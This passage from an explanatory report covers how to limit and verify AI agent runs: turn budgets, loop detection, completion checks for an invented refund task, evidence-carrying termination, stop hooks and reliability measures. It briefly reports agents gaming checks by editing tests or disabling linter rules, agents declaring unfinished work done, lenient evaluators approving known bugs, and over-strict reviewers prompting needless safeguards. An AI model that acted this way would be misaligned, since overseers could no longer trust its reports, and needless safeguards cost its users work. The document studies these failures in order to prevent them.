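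GLM repeated the same successful query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a preview of 20 rows. Some of the agent's saved instructions also named tables and fields that didn't exist. Opus worked around most of these problems.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than most comparisons of models, since neither model should have received systematically harder tasks. But Catovic doesn't report the number of tasks, success rates or costs, so readers can't tell how much of the 14% is due to chance, or whether GLM's extra calls produced better answers. The result also comes from this harness, with its faults, and may not hold for others. Funnel kept using GLM and now uses GLM-5.3, but hasn't published new figures.

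### Fixed limits and limits with an extension

A turn limit would have ended the run with 254 queries much sooner, but it is hard to choose one that doesn't also end good runs. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) tested turn limits on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the Trae coding agent with three models from 2025. They first ran the agent without a limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's turn counts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, these were 44, 52 and about 64 turns. After each tool result, the agent received a reminder of how many turns it had left. In two more versions, an agent that used up its first limit received one extension, to the next limit.

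| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet: solved, cost | Gemini 2.5 Pro: solved, cost | GPT-4.1: solved, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |

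The limit at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24–68% and changed the number of solved tasks by between −5 and +2. Gemini's costs fell the most because its longest runs were so expensive. Its turns fell by 28%, but its input tokens fell by 65%, and its provider charged a higher rate for very long prompts. With the tightest limit, Gemini produced no change to the code in 63 of the 100 tasks.

Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile for a fixed limit. Cost per solved task alone would favour a much tighter one, since a limit at the 25th percentile cut Claude's cost from $7.80 to $5.22 per solved task. But that limit also left 15 more tasks unsolved, and someone still has to do them. The limit at the 75th percentile saved $138 and lost four solutions. That is about $35 per lost solution, so the limit was worth having only if a programmer could do those repairs for less.

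The dollar savings are also too high for anyone who gets a caching discount, because Gao and Peng used list prices. If 98.6% of Claude's input had come from the cache at a tenth of the price, as in Kumar and Pandey's simulation, the unlimited runs would have cost about $90 and the limited ones about $71. The percentage saved would be similar, but the saving would have been only about $5 per lost solution.

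The extension saved a further 6–24% compared with a fixed limit at the same maximum, and the agents solved about as many tasks. They may have worked more economically because the reminder showed a smaller number. This is more likely than Gao and Peng's explanation that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks, since a run that finishes in 20 turns isn't charged for the other 44. With only one set of runs on 100 tasks, small differences in the number solved may be due to chance.

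Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, tested the version with the lower extension on all 500 tasks, using GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in two harnesses. They took the limits from a different set of tasks, as an operator would have to. Costs fell by 41.4% on average, but the agents solved 10.7 percentage points fewer tasks. This fits Gao and Peng's own figures, in which agents found between five and 11 fewer solutions with the same setting than with no limit.

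### Asking the agent whether to continue

The harness could end a run based on the agent's estimate of whether more work is worthwhile, instead of counting turns. In Guo and colleagues' own method, the agent gives a confidence score after each edit or test and stops if the score is above 90 out of 100. It also receives a summary of one similar task that it solved in the past. If the harness produces several candidate repairs, it stops producing more when confidence is high or very low. Across six combinations of model and harness, the method reduced costs by 32% on average and never lowered the solve rate by more than 0.2 points.

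Both parts of the method seem necessary. In the Trae harness with GPT-5-mini, removing the past example lowered the solve rate by 10.4 points because the agent stopped too soon. Keeping the example but removing the early stops made the runs cost slightly more than the original agent's. A business that has just started using an agent has no such examples.

Agents are worse at recognising that they are about to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each turn, they asked the model how much more budget it needed or whether success had become impossible. The models usually underestimated what they still needed. In runs that eventually failed, they still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

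Stopping each run at the model's first "impossible" verdict would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it was also the quickest to label runs impossible when they were going to succeed. An agent's request for "just a few more turns" is therefore weak evidence that a few will be enough.

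### Failures that come from the limit

When a limit is very low, a benchmark score may reflect the limit more than the agent's ability. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) varied the limit on tool calls for an agent that used DeepSeek V4-Flash to answer questions from a database. On the larger set of 258 questions, 118 runs hit a limit of ten calls, but only 11 hit a limit of 30. Accuracy rose sharply as the limit increased to 30 calls and then levelled off. With a generous limit, the average run needed about 13 turns, so a limit near the average would have cut off runs on many of the harder questions.

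*EpiBench* (2026), which tests models on research tasks involving text and images, found the same pattern at a smaller scale. Going from five to ten tool calls helped all the models it compared, but going from ten to 15 hardly helped.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute studied much larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with budgets of five to 30 million tokens per run. The harness summarised old messages when the prompt grew too long, and let the model submit repeated answers. In half the runs, it also told the model whether each answer was correct. They then compared the successes within the usual budget for each benchmark with those by the end of the run:

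| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

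The budget caused many apparent failures on the first two benchmarks. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer. A user who receives only the last answer would see less benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it.

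The tiny gain on SWE-bench Pro was measured from a starting budget equivalent to about 250 turns, so it doesn't show that every limit is harmless there. *Scrouting* (2026) used an official version of the benchmark with a limit of 50 model calls and $2. The agent gets no notice of the limit, and the harness submits whatever changes exist when the calls run out. Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from runs under very different conditions.

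Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, and on FrontierMath they mostly kept improving after the two oldest had levelled off. A limit that suited an older model may therefore be too low to show what a newer one can do.

### Budgets that the agent can see

An agent that doesn't know about a limit can't prepare for it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a counter of commands used to its harness because, without one, agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

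Gao and Peng also estimated how much their reminders helped. With the 75th-percentile limit, Claude solved 71 tasks with reminders, and they estimated it would have solved 63 without them. They got the second figure by taking the unlimited runs and counting every success that needed more turns than the limit as a failure, instead of running the agent without reminders. This method overstates the benefit of reminders for harnesses that submit unfinished work, because the agent may already have made the right repair when the limit ends the run.

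Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, did run agents with and without a visible budget. Their agents searched the web for facts that are hard to find. After every tool result, a "budget tracker" showed the number of searches and page visits used and remaining, along with advice on using them well. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark:

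| Version | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 barely changed how much the agent searched, since it usually stopped by itself long before reaching it. With the tracker and a limit of ten, it did as well as the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. But at the same limit, runs with the tracker cost more than runs without it, and the cost per correct answer was about the same (53¢ against 50¢).

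Showing agents their budget can also lead them to use all of it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When three small models of 7–8 billion parameters could see a budget of eight actions and the tool never worked, they mostly answered on the last action. With a budget of 16, they moved their answers to the sixteenth action and made roughly twice as many calls, without getting more answers right. Seeing a budget did lead the models to give an answer more often, and overall success rose.

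A larger model, Qwen3-32B, usually answered before the deadline, but it still made 46% more calls with the doubled budget and did no better. A visible token countdown may also cause the context anxiety described earlier in models that tend to rush when they seem short of space.

Whether a budget is set in turns or dollars also matters. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition between models, showed agents a limit of 30 turns and $1 per round. The agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

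### Detecting calls that lead nowhere

A harness can check for signs of a loop and let other long runs continue. *WorldBench* (2026) has a limit of 30 steps but ends a run sooner if the agent repeats an identical action five times in a row. A rule like this would have caught Funnel's repeated query after a few seconds or minutes, as long as the agent made no other calls in between.

A loop detector needs a careful definition of a repeat. All 254 of GLM's queries succeeded, so a detector that looks only for repeated errors would have missed them. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller that interrupts loops of failures. It lowered costs in every setting tested, across 579 tasks, but it also removed unneeded tools and added short instructions, so the saving can't be credited to loop detection alone. A strict rule against identical calls would also stop an agent that is only waiting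 for a download.

An agent can also get nowhere without repeating itself exactly. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to end runs after three consecutive answers with the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to judge each search result. Every model whose judgements they recorded called 97–100% of the broken tool's results useless, yet most of the models rarely stopped searching. The researchers then changed the harness so that after five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer:

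| Model | Original agent | Budget shown | Forced answer after five useless results | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

The forced answer raised success for all four models, and doubling the budget no longer changed when they stopped. Averaged over six patterns of tool failure, one of which had no failures, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 63.2% to 65.3%. Sonnet's gain could be chance, because it was measured on only 100 questions.

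Writing the same rule into the prompt worked less well, because the models followed it partly or not at all. The number five suits this experiment because any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a real search tool takes longer to recover, the rule may make the agent give up just before the tool works again. The rule also forces the agent to answer from memory, which is acceptable for a quiz question but not for the status of a customer's refund. For the refund, the harness should make the agent hand the case to a person.

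### Choosing and combining limits

Each kind of limit guards against a different waste, so an operator can use several together:

| Control | Main benefit | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Caps the cost of the worst run | Ends hard tasks that the agent would have solved |
| Limit with an extension | Can cost less than a fixed limit with the same maximum | Still loses tasks if the final limit is low, and the agent is a poor judge of how much more it needs |
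| Visible budget | Lets the agent deliver something in time | The agent may hurry, or use every call up to the deadline |
| Detection of repeated calls | Stops loops early | Misses reworded repeats and may interrupt legitimate waiting |

The operator should base a fixed limit on the number of turns that successful runs needed, including the difficult ones, and set it well above their average. Each limit applies only to one model in one harness. In the tests on linked software projects described earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 33 steps and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 153, so a limit of 60 would not interrupt most GPT runs but would probably end most DeepSeek runs early.

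The harness should also give an agent that changes records a chance to wrap up before it reaches its limit. The agent in the database study received a warning after using about 80% of its calls. A shop could use such a warning to have its agent start no new refunds, check the ones it has made and report what remains. If the limit still ends the run, the shop should look at the payment record before trying again.

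## Making completion depend on evidence

The shop can also open the payment record before a run ends and let the agent stop only if the record is right. This is a completion check, and building one takes five steps:

1. Write down what must be true at the end, before the agent starts.
2. Choose evidence for each condition. It should be something that would look different if the condition were false, such as a record, a test result or a log entry.
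3. Have something other than the agent compare the evidence with the condition. Software is enough for an amount or a status, but a question of quality needs a person or a separate model.
4. Tell the agent exactly what is missing, so that it can continue.
5. Decide how the run ends if the check can't pass. It should end as an honest failure, with a list of what the agent did and didn't finish.

### A completion check for the refund

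Take the customer who wants £40 back for a broken kettle and wants to cancel a second one. In this invented check, the agent submits a draft reply when it thinks it has finished, and the harness tests five conditions before the customer sees anything:

| Condition | Evidence | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one £40 refund for the broken kettle, to the card that paid for it | Payment record, opened afresh | "No £40 refund on record. Look up its status before paying again." |
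| The second kettle won't ship | Order and the warehouse's dispatch list | "The second kettle is still due to ship." |
| Nothing else on the order has changed | Copies of the order from before and after the run | "The toaster is cancelled too. Hand over to a person." |
| The agent confirmed the customer's identity before paying | Times of the two calls in the log | "The refund came before the identity check. Hand over to a person." |
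| The reply matches the records and the refund policy | Draft reply, both records and the policy | "The draft promises the money in two days. The policy says five working days." |

Suppose the agent refunds the £40 but forgets to cancel the second kettle, and its draft reply promises the money within two days. The harness returns the second and fifth messages to the agent. The agent cancels the kettle and corrects the date, the next check passes, and the harness sends the reply.

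If the second kettle has already left the warehouse, retrying won't help. After two failures on the same condition, the harness could hand the case and the results for all five conditions to a person. The customer should then hear that the refund has gone through and the cancellation hasn't.

The wording of the first message matters because a payment system may take a minute to show a new refund, and an agent that reads only "refund missing" might issue a second one. The third and fourth conditions go straight to a person because the agent can't safely repair those mistakes. Blocking the refund tool until the identity check has succeeded would be even better.

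The weakest part of any such check is the list of conditions. If the list leaves out the second kettle, the run passes while that kettle is on its way. A shop can write the general conditions once, but the details come from each customer's message. A separate model could extract the details and ask the customer to confirm them before the agent starts. The agent shouldn't write the list after doing the work, since it might include only what it remembered to do.

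### Evidence-carrying termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a strict version of this procedure in August 2026, called evidence-carrying termination. The tasks are questions about data, such as finding a value, adding up a total or comparing two periods. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has to find out how much a shop refunded in March. The method uses three documents:

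- **The contract** lists the answers that the task requires. For each one, it sets out which calculations the agent may use, what the data must cover and how many records it needs. The agent can't change it.
- **The ledger** records the tool results, including the source of each value, whether the call succeeded and what the data covers.
- **The certificate** is what the agent submits when it wants to stop. For each answer, it gives the value, the ledger entries behind it and the calculation. Here, it might give £120 as the sum of three refunds of £40, £30 and £50.

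Ordinary software, with no language model, then checks the certificate:

1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and to the current ledger, by comparing short codes computed from their contents.
2. It looks for missing answers and for extra ones that the contract forbids.
3. It looks up each cited entry and confirms that the call succeeded and that the data covers the right subject and dates.
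4. It confirms that the contract allows the calculation.
5. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's value.

A refund from April would fail at step 3, and a total of £130 would fail at step 5. After any failure, the agent receives a code for the reason and has to continue. An error in the checking software also counts as a failure, so a broken check never lets a run pass. A separate rule determines whether the agent is stuck, because one failed check doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

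Liu first applied the method to recorded situations from 36 tasks. Each task appeared once in a finished state and eight times with a planted fault, such as a missing answer or a value that had changed after the agent retrieved it. Evidence-carrying termination accepted all 36 finished states and none of the 288 faulty ones. A critic taken from existing software accepted 252 of the faulty ones, as many as a rule that accepts the agent's "done" signal without checking it. The critic classified the agent as stuck in the other 36, although the agent could still have recovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the full log, accepted 56 faulty states, classified 15 as stuck and did not accept 18 of the 36 finished ones.

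Liu planted the kinds of fault that the software checks for, which makes the zero less surprising. The results from removing one check at a time are more informative. Without the search for missing answers, the method accepted all 36 states with a missing answer, and without the repeated calculation it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Removing the test for invented references made no difference, because other checks caught those faults.

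The second experiment let agents act. Liu wrote 24 new tasks and started each from two positions. In one, the agent already had all the evidence it needed. In the other, something was missing or wrong, but the agent could still put it right. Both are necessary because a rule that never lets an agent stop would look perfect on the incomplete starts alone. Each of four stopping methods ran three times from every start, for a total of 576 runs, with at most four decisions and three extra tool calls per run. The main results leave out two tasks that tested conflicting records:

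| Stopping method | Unsupported stops, from 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, from all 132 starts | Needless continuations, from 66 complete starts | Decision turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Existing critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Model that reads the full log | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

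The main comparison is with the controller, which gives an agent one attempt to recover when it seems stuck. Evidence-carrying termination reduced unsupported stops from 40 of 66 to none, a difference of 61 percentage points (95% interval 41 to 79). On three kinds of fault absent from the first experiment, it made no unsupported stops in 18 runs, while the controller made six.

An agent can avoid a bad stop and still fail to finish the task. Neither method continued needlessly from a complete start, so each should have finished all 66 of those runs. From the 66 incomplete starts, evidence-carrying termination would then have reached 31 supported completions and the controller 26. The new method finished only about five more tasks, and about 35 of its incomplete starts ended without a completion. Liu doesn't report how many of these 35 the harness declared stuck and how many ran out of decisions.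 An open failure is still better for the person waiting than a false answer, but someone has to do the remaining work.

On average, the method used 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds per run than the controller, which added about $0.0025 to the cost of each run. Over 132 runs, it prevented 40 unsupported stops for about 32 cents, or less than a cent each. Preventing each one would cost more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all runs reach the check with something missing.

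These tasks are small, with synthetic data and simulated tools, and the second experiment covers six types of question with a single model set-up. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a shop's agent would stop too early. The method also shows only that an answer follows from the ledger, not that the ledger is true. If a payment tool reports a refund that the bank later rejects, the certificate still passes. For tasks that change records, the contract should therefore require rereading the record after the last change.

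### Feature lists and agreed definitions of done

Nobody can reduce a whole web application to a few values and calculations, so Anthropic's engineers have used longer lists and a less formal judge. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a problem with projects that span several sessions. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and a later agent would sometimes see that some features existed and declare the whole job done.

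Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session turn the user's request into a detailed list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. The entry for the "New Chat" button had five steps, including clicking the button and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. An agent that checks the state of the project halfway through can now see from the list which work is unfinished.

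Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, describe each later session in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The agent reads the progress notes, starts the application and confirms that it still works. It then picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing.

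The list stops an agent from forgetting features, but the agent that built a feature also decides whether it passes. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's work, Anthropic therefore told agents that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It also stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to alter JSON than ordinary formatted text. ZenML notes that Anthropic gave no figures for how much any of this helped.

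In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which one agent plans a product, another builds it and a third evaluates it, so the builder doesn't decide when its own work is done. Before the builder writes any code for a feature, it proposes what it will make and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. The agreement for one part of a game-making program had 27 criteria. After the builder finishes, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it on several measures. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the builder gets the work back with a list of faults.

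Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced playable games, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, about $200 for six hours by Prabaker and Wilson's account.

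This is one run of each kind, and they differed both in the evaluator and in the planner, which had expanded the request into 16 features. The comparison shows that the whole harness can produce a better program, but not how much of the improvement came from checking.

### Goal conditions and stop hooks

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a completion check without building such a harness. A stop hook is a check that runs whenever Claude tries to stop. A goal is a simpler version for one session, where the developer types a condition such as "all tests in this folder pass". VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that LangChain, Google and OpenAI also offer ways to prevent early exits.

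| Check | What decides | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | A small, fast model | The conversation so far |
| Stop hook with a prompt | A Claude model | The information that Claude Code passes to the hook |
| Stop hook with a script | The developer's code | Anything the code can read or run |
| Stop hook with an agent (experimental) | A separate Claude agent | Files and the results of its own tool calls |

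For a goal, the small model returns one of three verdicts, each with a reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude continues and uses the reason as guidance. The goal ends if the verdict is "met", which the log records as achieved, or "impossible", which it records as failed. The "impossible" verdict provides the exit from step 5, though it relies on the small model to recognise a hopeless task.

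That model can't open a file or run a test, so Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* advises developers to choose a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate. A good condition names a measurable result, a way to prove it and anything that must not change along the way. "The refund is complete" would be a poor condition for the shop's agent, because the small model might judge it met from the agent's confident claim alone. "The payment record, opened after the refund, shows exactly one payment of £40 to the original card" is better because the record itself has to appear in the conversation.

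A developer can also add "or stop after 20 turns", where a turn is everything Claude does before it next tries to stop. The small model also judges this clause from the conversation, so it is less dependable than a limit that the harness counts. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends such a cap and also shows an instruction telling Claude not to return partly verified work. The two need to go together because, without a cap, an agent that can't complete the last check has no permitted way to report that.

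A script is the strictest option in the table. If it blocks Claude from stopping, Claude receives the reason and keeps working. But Anthropic's guide to hooks describes two ways a run can end without passing the check. First, if the hook blocks eight consecutive attempts to stop and Claude makes no tool calls between them, Claude Code ends the run and shows a warning. This prevents an endless loop when the check is faulty and the agent has nothing left to do. Developers can raise the limit if a task needs more attempts.

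Second, a script that crashes doesn't normally prevent the agent from stopping. Claude Code treats most unexpected exit codes as hook errors and lets the agent stop, while Liu's software makes the agent continue. Developers can change the setting so that a failed hook blocks the agent from stopping, and they should break the check on purpose once to see what happens. In either case, a run can end without passing, so the operator should treat it as unfinished unless a pass was recorded.

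The eight-block rule also doesn't replace a budget. It applies only when an agent is blocked eight times in a row without making a tool call, so an agent that makes a useless call between attempts could keep going until another limit stops it.

### Lenient evaluators and needless objections

A separate evaluator is still a language model, and the tests of model judges described earlier give little reason to trust one without preparation. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. Prabaker and Wilson saw early evaluators note bugs and leave them for later.

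According to Anthropic, it is much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a builder critical of its own work. An Anthropic engineer read the evaluator's logs, found decisions that differed from a person's judgement and changed the prompt to address them. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

A review can also be too strict. Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. An agent that acts on all of them adds tests and safeguards for situations that can't occur, so the guide recommends limiting the reviewer to faults that affect correctness or a stated requirement.

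The same model can also make both mistakes. In Liu's second experiment, the model that read the full log allowed 18 unsupported stops and kept 21 finished runs going. Making it stricter would probably have reduced the unsupported stops but kept more finished runs going. When software can determine whether a condition is met, as with the amount of a refund, there is no need to accept either risk.

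### Passing the check without doing the job

A program can pass its tests and still not work. ZenML reports that Claude would change the code, test small parts of it and not notice that the feature didn't work for a user. Prabaker and Wilson give the example of a program with a fault in how it matched web addresses. The program passed tests of this kind, but the fault could have broken the finished product.

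An evaluator can catch many of these faults by testing the product as a user would, but only if it can perceive them. The browser tool in Anthropic's 2025 harness couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them had more bugs. In a later project, Claude built a music program and could operate its controls but couldn't hear the result. People who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor. A person has to check whatever the evaluator can't see or hear.

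An agent can also meet the wording of a condition but miss its purpose. If the only condition is that the second kettle won't ship, the agent can satisfy it by cancelling the customer's entire order. The refund check therefore also compares the rest of the order before and after the run.

In coding, the usual shortcut is to change the test. Proxify says in a playbook for developers, without giving figures, that Claude sometimes turns off a code-checking tool's rules instead of fixing the code that breaks them. Developers can easily reduce the risk by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, or by having the stop hook reject any run that changed them. A hook that monitors only the editing tool isn't enough, because Claude can also change files with a shell command.

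Neither measure helps if the conditions are too narrow, so a person should still read a random sample of the runs that passed and add a condition for each new kind of failure they find.

### Teams that check the parts and not the whole

When several agents share a job, each may test its own part while none tests the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

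The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the logs to find out what the agents had done. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams were less likely than single agents to try the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to attempt a repair once they had discovered this. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points, but it shrank to about four among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and repair.

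The researchers point out that this doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the gap, because they observed those behaviours rather than assigning them. The explanation also fits less well for their second coding task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles. The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a smaller gap in that task, which could be chance.

The experiment did assign different ways of organising the team, so it gives better evidence on remedies. In one arrangement, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. This didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either.

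In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder had the authority to change any file to meet them. Appointing that coder without the written requirements raised the share of cases caught by 79 points for Mythos Preview, but on the news task it improved the average safety score by only 1.5 points. The study tested only Claude models, on tasks that set safety against cost, so the results may not carry over to ordinary work.

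If one of the shop's agents handles refunds and another handles cancellations, the completion check should still run once on the whole request, after both have finished. One agent or person should be responsible for the result and able to send either part back.

### When a check is no longer worth its cost

Anthropic's evaluator became less useful when the model improved. With Opus 4.5, building the game maker was at the limit of what the builder could do alone, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the builder handled many such tasks well by itself, so the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead" for them. Anthropic removed the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build.

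The evaluator still found faults in harder work. The music program took about four hours and $124 to build with Opus 4.6. The first review found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when the current model can't do a task reliably alone. This conclusion rests on an engineer's experience with a few projects rather than a controlled comparison, but an operator can test it.

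Removing one part of the harness at a time shows which parts matter. When Anthropic first cut many parts at once, it couldn't reproduce the earlier quality or tell which part had mattered. An operator can also keep the evaluator running for a while after a model change and count the real faults it finds. If an evaluation costs 20p and one run in 100 has a fault that only the evaluator catches, each such fault costs £20 to find. If a better model reduces that to one run in 1,000, the cost rises to £200. That may still be reasonable for a payment system, but not for draft e-mails. Opening a payment record costs so little that the shop can keep that check whichever model it uses.

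## Deciding how far an agent can run unsupervised

Completion checks make it safer to leave an agent alone, but the shop still has to choose which tasks it may handle unsupervised. The success rate helps with that choice but isn't enough, because two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can need very different supervision. One may fail occasionally at every kind of task, while the other fails only at a few kinds.

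### Three agents with the same success rate

The measure pass^k shows this difference. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate runs. If the agent has a chance *p* of succeeding at a task, and one run doesn't affect another, it succeeds twice with probability *p* × *p* and *k* times with probability *p*ᵏ. For a set of *n* tasks, pass^k is the average of these probabilities:

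pass^k = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*ₙᵏ) ÷ *n*

Three invented agents all have an average success rate of 80%:

| Agent | Chance of success | Five successes out of five (pass^5) | At least one success in two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80% on every task | 0.8⁵ = 33% | 96% |
| Mixed | 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | (1 + 0.6⁵) ÷ 2 = 54% | 92% |
| All-or-nothing | 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

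The shop can't make the even agent safer by choosing its tasks, because they all carry the same risk. The shop has to check every run, but a second attempt after a failed check usually works. The mixed agent can do half its tasks alone, and people can concentrate on the other half. With the all-or-nothing agent, retrying wastes money, and people should keep the tasks it can't do. Dividing tasks this way works only if the shop can recognise the difficult requests in advance, for example because they involve a discount code.

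If 100 different customer requests come in, each of the three agents will fail at about 20 of them, whatever its pass^5. Pass^5 is most useful for recurring jobs, such as the same sales report every Monday, and for finding out whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

Real agents usually fall between these patterns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^5 on these tasks was therefore at least about 33%, while an agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^5 of 3%. However, METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would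 pass all six runs about half the time, so GPT-5 may not be fully reliable on the tasks it always passed.

It is also easy to overestimate pass^k from only a few runs. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, cubing 6/8 gives 42% for pass^3. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of three runs in which every run succeeded. Eight runs form 56 possible groups of three, and 20 of those contain only successes, which gives 36%.

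### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether the system behaves the same way each time, whether it keeps working when conditions change, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm those failures do.

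The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, counting GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings as two. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

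| Dimension | Measure | How they calculated it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result | Low for all models |
| | Kinds of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs | Much higher than for the order of actions |
| | Order of actions | How many changes turn one run's sequence into another's | Agents choose similar actions in a different order |
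| | Resources | How much cost, time and calls vary between runs | Large variations, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy | Large differences between models |
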